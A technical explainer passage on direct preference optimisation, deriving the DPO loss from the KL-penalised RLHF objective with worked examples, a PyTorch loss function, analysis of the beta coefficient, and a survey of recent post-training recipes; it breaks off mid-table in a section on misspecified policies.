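# Direct preference optimisation and related losses: how log-ratio losses against a reference model are derived and what their gradients do

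## Background: policies, cross-entropy, preferences and the KL penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. The loss falls as the trained model makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the other, than a frozen copy of the model does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed the method as a substitute for reinforcement learning, and many variants have followed. DPO starts from an older objective, a reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy, and uses the log-probability of each whole response.

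### The log-probability of a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Generation, as Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes it, consists of predicting the next token again and again until the response is complete. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, π, and π(y|x) is the probability of the response y given the prompt x. If y has the tokens y_1 to y_T, that probability is the product of the T token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

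log π(y|x) = log π(y_1|x) + log π(y_2|x, y_1) + … + log π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or about −1.02 (using natural logarithms throughout). The tokens of a finished response are known in advance, so one pass through the network gives every term, even if someone else wrote the response or the model would almost never produce it. Each term is zero or negative, so long responses tend to score lower than short ones. For example, 200 tokens at 0.8 each have a total log-probability of −44.6, which is a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

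### Cross-entropy and its gradient

The most direct way to change a policy is to train it on good responses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or cross-entropy training, takes a dataset D of prompts with responses worth imitating and minimises their average negative log-probability. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) gives the loss in its usual form:

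L_SFT = −E_{(x,y)∼D} [log π(y|x)]

This loss splits into one term per token, so a single position is enough to show what it does. The network's last layer outputs a raw score z_i, called a logit, for each token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If the token in the data is token k, the loss at this position is

ℓ = −log p_k = −z_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

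Now differentiate with respect to one logit z_i. The first term contributes −1 if i is the target k and nothing otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_i again. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the push on the vector of logits is

−∇_z ℓ = e_k − p

where e_k is the target's one-hot vector, with a 1 at position k and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is the target. The push on the logits is (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1), so the target's logit rises and the logit of the most probable other token falls the most. The push shrinks as the target's probability rises. At a probability of 0.99, the push on the target's logit is only 0.01.

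Cross-entropy has no term for responses the model should avoid, and minimising it trains the model to imitate good and bad responses alike if the data contain both. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception shared by half of people, which a model should know about but should not assert in half of its answers about it. They also point out that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one.

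### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). The usual way to turn such pairs into a score is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. With r_1 and r_2 as short forms for the rewards of the two responses, the formula is

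P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, judges should prefer each one 50% of the time. If one has a reward of 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and judges should prefer the first about 82% of the time. Adding 10 to both of these rewards leaves that probability unchanged, while doubling them instead raises the difference to 3 and the probability to about 95%.

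Nobody observes r, so researchers fit a network r_φ to the pairs. This reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra linear layer that outputs a single number. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the observed choices:

L_R = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D} [log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))]

This loss is cross-entropy with two options instead of a whole vocabulary. If the reward model orders a pair correctly by a difference of 1.5, it gives the correct order a probability of 0.82. The loss is then 0.20, and the gradient towards a larger difference has size 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If the model orders the pair wrongly by the same amount, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient has size 0.82. The pairs the model gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so it doesn't fix the reward's zero point. Rafailov and colleagues mention that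 earlier work shifted the rewards to an average of zero.

### The KL penalty and the RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the canonical recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in March 2022, and it has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations with the cross-entropy loss.
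2. Sample several responses per prompt, ask people to compare them, and fit a reward model to the comparisons.
3. Train the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The third stage needs a restraint. The reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and far away from them a high score may mean nothing. RLHF therefore charges the policy for its distance from a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model itself. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, writes as an average over the policy's own responses:

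KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π(·|x)} [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The quantity in brackets is the log-ratio of a response, which is the logarithm of the policy's probability for that response divided by the reference model's. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and the divergence is their average under the policy, 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and exchanging the two models in this example gives 0.22.

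With this penalty, the objective of the third stage is

max_π E_{x∼D, y∼π(·|x)} [r_φ(x, y)] − β E_{x∼D} [KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. If the policy makes a response 100 times more likely than the reference model does, the log-ratio is 4.6. The penalty then subtracts 0.46 from the response's reward at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1, and few responses would have a high enough reward to justify the larger penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that if β were zero, the best policy would put all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. The penalty therefore preserves variety as well as keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate.

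Because text consists of discrete tokens, the expected reward cannot be differentiated directly through the sampled response. The standard pipeline therefore used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in steps of limited size.

Researchers in 2023 wanted to get rid of that third stage. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that RLHF, unlike SFT, requires training a reward model and repeatedly generating answers. Generation is slow, and the machines have to hold several networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and usually a further network that estimates future reward. Rafailov and colleagues called the procedure complex and often unstable. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF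 in the open, and most "aligned" models had gone through only SFT. These difficulties were enough to make DPO attractive, since its loss needed only a fixed set of preference pairs and ordinary gradient descent. It still took until the autumn for people to find data and settings that worked, in particular surprisingly low learning rates.

### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data are responses sampled from the policy being trained, while off-policy data come from any other source, such as an older checkpoint, a different model or a human writer. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation* classes DPO as off-policy because it learns from a static dataset and samples no new responses.

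In practice, preference data can be on-policy to different degrees. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the pairs are sampled from the reference model, which is identical to the policy at the first step. The data are therefore on-policy at first and become more off-policy as the policy changes. A public dataset of other models' responses is off-policy from the start. Online DPO keeps the data on-policy by sampling new responses from the current policy for every batch. It has a judge pick a better and a worse response, then applies the same loss to them.

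Views have shifted on how much it matters whether the responses come from the model being trained. According to Lambert's chapter, the open recipe Tülu 3 showed in November 2024 that a preference dataset should include some responses from that model. In 2025 the teams behind two other open model families, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, relied instead on the delta learning hypothesis, that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than where they came from. Both teams took their chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

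### DPO in current practice

DPO was most central to post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a usable one, in 2024. According to Lambert and Timbers, Meta trained Llama 3 that year in six rounds of filtering, SFT and DPO without online reinforcement learning, and Tülu 3 set the pattern of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centrepiece in January 2025. In 2026, multi-teacher on-policy distillation is spreading. Developers train a set of specialist models, then train one student on its own responses to match the specialists' token probabilities. Two large NVIDIA models follow this pattern, and the outlines of their training pipelines don't mention DPO. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) outlines a pipeline of SFT, RLVR and this kind of distillation,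 and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds a stage of RLHF for the Super model.

Many other open models still use DPO, often as a step that takes little compute before reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) skips a separate SFT stage and begins post-training with DPO, on the grounds that off-policy pairs teach traits such as output format and the model's identity with much less compute than on-policy search. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a smaller multimodal model from NVIDIA, combines DPO with a classifier loss before several rounds of reinforcement learning. Simpler recipes end with DPO. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes two stages of SFT followed by DPO on the Olmo 3 preference data.

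DPO can converge and still leave a model less accurate than the SFT checkpoint it started from. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes this result in the first DPO run on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The developers suspected the load-balancing mechanism, which spreads tokens evenly over the experts. Switching it off reduced the share of tokens whose top expert differed from the SFT model's from 54% to 5%. DPO then raised the average over twelve benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7, although the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 81.5 to 77.1.

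Other projects run DPO after reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses online DPO at this point to improve the model's conversation. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, also ran DPO after reinforcement learning, on two open Swiss models. They released the 70-billion-parameter model straight after DPO, and gave the 8-billion-parameter model a short further stage of self-distillation, which used a judge's feedback to bring its responses closer to the project's charter. Online DPO alone was enough for the smaller model, but it made the larger model's responses short and brittle, so the team first trained the larger model with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. Preference training raised the average on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. The team set β to 25 in the fixed-dataset stage and to 0.1 in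 the online stage. The fixed-dataset loss divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, so for a 250-token response, a β of 25 is equivalent to 0.1 without that division. *Limite 1B* (2026) also normalises by length, in one epoch of DPO after distillation from a teacher model.

Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. Lambert suggests that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models, and that DPO helps most in recipes that mix training data from many teacher models. The open reports fit these views, but Lambert presents them as a hypothesis, and the recipes of closed models are mostly unpublished. OpenAI does sell DPO as a service, and the experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used it to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini.

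## From the KL-penalised reward objective to the DPO loss

RLHF uses reinforcement learning to optimise a KL-penalised objective that has an exact solution. DPO inverts this solution to express the unknown reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it, then fits that policy to the preference pairs.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that the policy can give any probabilities at all to the possible responses. The objective for this prompt is

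J(π) = E_{y∼π} [r(x, y)] − β E_{y∼π} [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Both averages run over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one. Taking out a factor of −β and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) gives

J(π) = −β E_{y∼π} [log ( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) )]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in the inner denominator. That expression is not a probability distribution, because its values don't sum to one over all responses. Their sum is called the partition function:

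Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) produces a proper distribution, which is the reference model tilted towards responses with high rewards:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The inner denominator equals Z(x) π*(y|x), so the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximiser and the objective's maximum is β log Z(x). Since this holds for each prompt separately, it also holds for the average over prompts.

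For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref · exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing by this number gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.350 and a KL divergence of 0.323 from the reference model, so its objective is 1.027, which equals log Z. The reference model has no KL penalty, but its objective is only 0.7. A policy that always produced C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.609, so its objective would be 0.391. Response B becomes slightly less likely under the optimal policy, even though its reward is above the reference model's average, because a response gains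 probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.027 here.

A second proof works by calculus. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting a model to individual users while it generates text, adds a Lagrange multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x, y) − β (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + 1) + μ = 0

The log-ratio of every response must therefore equal r/β plus the same constant, and normalising gives π* again. The objective is strictly concave for β > 0, so π* is the only maximiser.

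The formula is older than DPO. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. On this view, RLHF separates choosing a target distribution from finding a policy close to it. Reinforcement learning is one way to find that policy, and DPO is another.

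The formula for π* is hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of exactly 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation even with a trained reward model.

### From the optimum to the loss

DPO avoids this sum by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

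r(x, y) = β log (π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example, adding log Z = 1.027 to the three log-ratios recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this step as reading the optimal-policy theorem in reverse.

The step works for any policy, not only for one that somebody has already optimised. Take any π that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref, and define its implicit reward as

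r̂(x, y) = β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

For this reward, the partition function is Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1, and the optimal policy is π itself. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that every policy therefore solves the KL-penalised problem for its own implicit reward. Fitting the implicit reward to the preferences thus also gives the optimal policy for that reward, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

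The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β [log (π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log (π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]

In the example, the log-ratio of C minus that of B is 0.973 + 0.027 = 1, the difference between their rewards. The difference between C and A is 2. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model would prefer C to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and C to A with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The partition functions would not cancel for responses to two different prompts, because they differ between prompts.

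The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy being trained, and chooses its parameters to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Minimising the average negative log-probability of those preferences gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D} [log σ(β log (π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log (π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. If h is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's log-ratio, and m = βh is the scaled margin, then the loss on one pair is −log σ(m).

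At the start of training every log-ratio is normally zero, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693, on every pair. If judges compare A, B and C many times and follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios of A, B and C are a, a + 1 and a + 2 for some number a. The probabilities must sum to one, so 0.5e^a + 0.3e^(a+1) + 0.2e^(a+2) = 1. This gives a = −1.027, and the policy is again 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. If the three pairs occur equally often, the lowest average loss is 0.51. It can't reach zero because the judges sometimes prefer the response with the lower reward.

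*FestDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to few-step generators, states the general result that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss and the KL-penalised objective have the same optimal policy. This result holds at the minimum of the loss, given ideal data and an unrestricted policy, so a real training run may produce a different policy.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO optimised the original objective in a setting with a known reward. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively and used a sentiment classifier both to label the pairs and to measure the reward. With β between 0.05 and 5, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. Both methods optimised the same objective, so the advantage must have come from the optimisation. The test was small, and its reward was much simpler than human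 judgement.

### The loss in code

The loss needs four numbers per pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference model. The tokens of the prompt don't count. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the calculation is

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def preference_loss(pol_w, pol_l, ref_w, ref_l, beta=0.1):
    ratio_w = pol_w - ref_w          # log-ratio, chosen response
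    ratio_l = pol_l - ref_l          # log-ratio, rejected response
    h = ratio_w - ratio_l            # log-ratio margin
    loss = -F.logsigmoid(beta * h).mean()
    return loss, beta * ratio_w.detach(), beta * ratio_l.detach()
```

The second and third outputs are the implicit rewards. Developers log them to see how often the chosen response has the higher reward, and `detach` keeps them out of the gradient. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once for the whole dataset before training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that this halves peak memory use. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps.

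### Equivalent rewards

The cancellation of Z(x) raises the question of whether DPO can learn everything a reward model can. A reward model can output any function of the prompt and response, but implicit rewards are computed from a policy's probabilities, which must sum to 1. In the example, no policy has implicit rewards of 0, 1 and 2, because the probabilities would have to be 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478.

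Rafailov and colleagues show that this restriction excludes nothing that matters to the objective. They call rewards r and r′ equivalent if r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), where f depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, since f(x) cancels in every reward difference. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) multiplies both π_ref exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β). If the rewards in the example were 10, 11 and 12, Z would be about 61,500 instead of 2.793, but π* would still be 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

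By Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, provided that β > 0 and the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Ordinary language models meet the second condition because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from any reward in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is in the same class, and it equals the implicit reward of the optimal policy. For the three responses, the new rewards are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973.

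A further proposition is that each class contains only one such reward. Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ differed by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Summing over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) = 0 and the policies are identical. The requirement that probabilities sum to one therefore determines the per-prompt constant that the reward-model loss leaves undetermined.

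DPO can thus represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can, and each set of preferences over all possible responses corresponds to exactly one policy for a given β and reference model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a finite dataset identifies this policy or that gradient descent finds it. It also doesn't make implicit rewards comparable between prompts, because the derivation subtracts a different β log Z(x) from the rewards for each prompt. A response with an implicit reward of 0.9 isn't necessarily better than a response to another prompt with 0.4.

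Rafailov and colleagues interpret the missing term, β log Z(x), in reinforcement learning terms as the value of the prompt under the reference policy. Subtracting it from the reward leaves the optimum unchanged, but PPO's gradient estimates can be very noisy without a baseline of this kind. In RLHF, an extra network that estimates future reward supplies the baseline, which DPO does not need.

### Rankings of more than two responses

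Some datasets rank several responses to each prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from all K, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. Each response is chosen with a probability proportional to exp(r) among those still available. If y_1 is the highest-ranked response and y_K the lowest, then

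P(y_1 ≻ y_2 ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = Π_{k=1}^{K} exp(r(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r(x, y_j))

Substituting β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x) for each reward puts the same factor in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so Z(x) cancels again. The loss for a ranking is

L = −E [Σ_{k=1}^{K} log ( exp(r̂(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r̂(x, y_j)) )]

In the example, exp(r̂) is 0.358 for A, 0.973 for B and 2.645 for C. For the ranking C, B, A, the probability of the first choice is 2.645/3.976 = 0.665 and that of the second is 0.973/1.331 = 0.731. The last choice has only one option, so the ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With K = 2, the formula reduces to the ordinary DPO loss. According to Lambert, practitioners use the ranking version far less than the pairwise one.

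### What β controls

Since β is the price of moving away from the reference model, a larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to it, as the same three responses show:

| β | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Expected reward | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
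| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.76 | 0.003 |

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even though β multiplies the log-ratio margin h in the DPO loss and so might seem to push the policy further away. The data fix the product m = βh, so a larger β needs a smaller h. Suppose judges prefer one response to another 80% of the time. The expected loss on this pair is −0.8 log σ(βh) − 0.2 log σ(−βh), which is lowest when σ(βh) = 0.8, or βh = log 4 ≈ 1.386. This requires h = 13.9 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm) with β = 0.1, but only 2.8 with β = 0.5. Relative to the reference model, β = 0.1 therefore multiplies the odds between the two responses by 4¹⁰, about a million, while β = 0.5 multiplies them by 4² = 16.

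Published descriptions sometimes reverse the effect of β on how far the policy moves from the reference. *SP^2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes larger values of β as "enforcing stronger updates" and smaller ones as giving "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". Its method gives each pair its own β between 0.03 and 0.3, with the largest values for pairs that other language models rate as having a large and certain difference in quality. These pairs get larger updates at the start of training because β also multiplies the gradient. At the optimum, however, a preference of 80% corresponds to h = 4.6 for β = 0.3 and h = 46 for β = 0.03, so the pairs with the largest β need to move the least. The method achieved higher length-controlled win rates than DPO with a single tuned β on two of four models. This result is too mixed to show which effect mattered more.

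The survey by Raheja and Pochhi contains a similar contradiction. It attributes mode collapse, in which a model produces little variety, to overly strong KL penalties in its introduction but to weak regularisation in its table of failures. The optimum supports the table, because probability concentrates on C as β falls.

β is the weight on the KL penalty, and the resulting KL distance also depends on the rewards, so Lambert's statement that β sets the distance is slightly inaccurate too. In the example, doubling the rewards while keeping β = 1 gives the same policy as halving β, and the divergence rises from 0.32 to 0.92. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes a related point about noise in the labels. If judges choose response w over response l with probability σ((r_w − r_l)/s), where s measures their noise, and the KL penalty has coefficient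 λ, then β in the DPO loss equals λ/s. Preference data alone can't separate λ from s. The usual derivation sets s = 1, which makes β equal to the KL coefficient.

These results describe the optimum, and a training run with a limited number of steps may stop well before reaching it. Since β also scales the gradient, a very small β can leave the policy almost where it started. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final KL divergence per token from 0.54 to 0.83, in line with the usual reading that a smaller β allows more divergence, but at β = 0.0005 the policy hardly moved.

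Kruzhilov explains this pattern by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops when the gradient with respect to h falls below some threshold τ. The margin at that point is

h = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ

Below β = 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start. The margin peaks near β = 4.6τ and then shrinks as β grows. With τ estimated at about 0.0006, the peak is near β = 0.003. Common settings such as 0.1 are well above this, in the range where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The threshold τ depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so the peak will differ between set-ups.

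Because the loss depends only on βh, a lower DPO loss is also no reason to prefer one β over another. Kruzhilov ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, once with β = 0.01 and once with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. The validation losses were nearly identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses with a baseline, differed by about 14 percentage points.

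The best β has often been lower than the common default of 0.1. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β on two 7-billion-parameter models. The Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.0 at β = 0.1 to 16.3 at 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at 0.005. The Tulu 2 model did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. Smaller β also led to larger changes in token probabilities, as the derivation predicts.

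Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model ranked validation pairs correctly. At β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward was higher for the better response in 72% of pairs, but the model gave that response the higher probability in only 50%. At β = 0.005, the figures were 77% and 70%. The rankings by reward and by probability also differ in the three-response example at β = 2. B has a higher reward and log-ratio than A, but A remains slightly more probable because the reference model gave it a higher probability.

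More recent models show a similar optimum. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, tried β values from 0.2 down to 0.002 on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Standard DPO scored best on average across eleven benchmarks near β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. Unlike in Kruzhilov's runs with very small β, the policy moved away from its starting point, probably because the AdamW optimiser rescales each update and so cancels much of the effect of β on the gradient. The team's variant weakens the penalty on tokens in the rejected response that resemble useful behaviour in chosen ones. It performed best at β = 0.002, where it beat standard DPO at any setting. A small β therefore need not ruin a model, and some of the damage seems to come from lowering the probability of tokens that did not make the rejected response worse.

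## What the derivation assumes, and what happens when an assumption fails

The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent the optimum, the data cover the responses that matter, and training reaches the minimum that the loss would have with unlimited data. When an assumption fails, the effect ranges from slightly wrong probabilities to a policy that gets a lower reward than the reference model.

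### Preferences that no reward can express

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two rewards. Around any three responses these differences must cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Suppose judges prefer A to B with odds of 2 to 1 (67%), and B to C with the same odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for A over C must then be 4 to 1 (80%). If judges prefer A to C only 70% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three pairs, even though all three preferences agree with the ranking A, B, C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives 63% for A over B, 63% for B over C and 74% for A over C.

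Cycles do more damage, and they can arise even when each judge is consistent. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The DPO loss on the pooled data is lowest when all three implicit rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from these comparisons.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure such violations with a quantity they call the triangle-curl. If f*(y, y′) is the true log-odds of preferring y to y′, the curl of three responses is

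curl = f*(y_1, y_2) + f*(y_2, y_3) + f*(y_3, y_1)

The curl is 0.54 in the example with a consistent ranking and 2.08 in the cycle. The triangle-curl, I, is the average of the squared curl over random prompts and independently drawn responses. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they follow the model, every curl is zero by the cancellation above. Conversely, if every curl is zero, then f*(y, y′) = f*(y, u) − f*(y′, u) for any fixed response u, so f* is a difference between two scores, where the score of each response y is f*(y, u).

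The triangle-curl also limits how low the DPO loss can go. The best achievable loss exceeds the loss from predicting the true probability for every pair, and this excess is at most I/24 plus a term for the limits of the network, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²I/6, so a larger network can't remove it. For the cycle, with each response equally likely in every draw, I/24 is 0.040 and the actual excess is 0.038. The lower bound is much weaker, at 0.0016 for δ = 0.1.

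Wills and colleagues relate the excess loss to the policy's accuracy, which is how often the policy, compared with the reference model, raises the better response's probability relative to the other's. If the excess loss is ε, this accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the best possible value. The guarantee is loose, since an excess loss of 0.038 allows a shortfall of 28 percentage points. The accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of generated text.

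The main defence of DPO is that standard RLHF has the same problem, because its usual reward model also assumes Bradley–Terry. It is also unclear how large the triangle-curl is in practice, and Wills and colleagues leave a method for estimating it from data to future work. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no triangles, so this test can't detect a violation in it.

### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

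The derivation treats the policy as a table in which training can change every probability independently. Gopalan points out in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that a real model has several billion weights, while a reward function must score every possible response to every possible prompt. The implicit rewards that a network can produce therefore form a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all reward functions.

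If the true reward lies off this surface, DPO finds a kind of nearest point on it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that the DPO loss is lowest where the policy minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(p*(y, y′|x) ‖ p_π(y, y′|x))

Here n is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses, p* is the true probability of preferring y to y′, and p_π is the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. If the true reward lies on the surface, every KL term can be zero, so the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts determine which pairs the policy gets right.

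A small example shows how badly this can go. One prompt has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Any increase in the first response's probability relative to the third's comes with a decrease in the second's. With β = 1 and labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the results are:

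| Policy | Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 | θ | Probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | none | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
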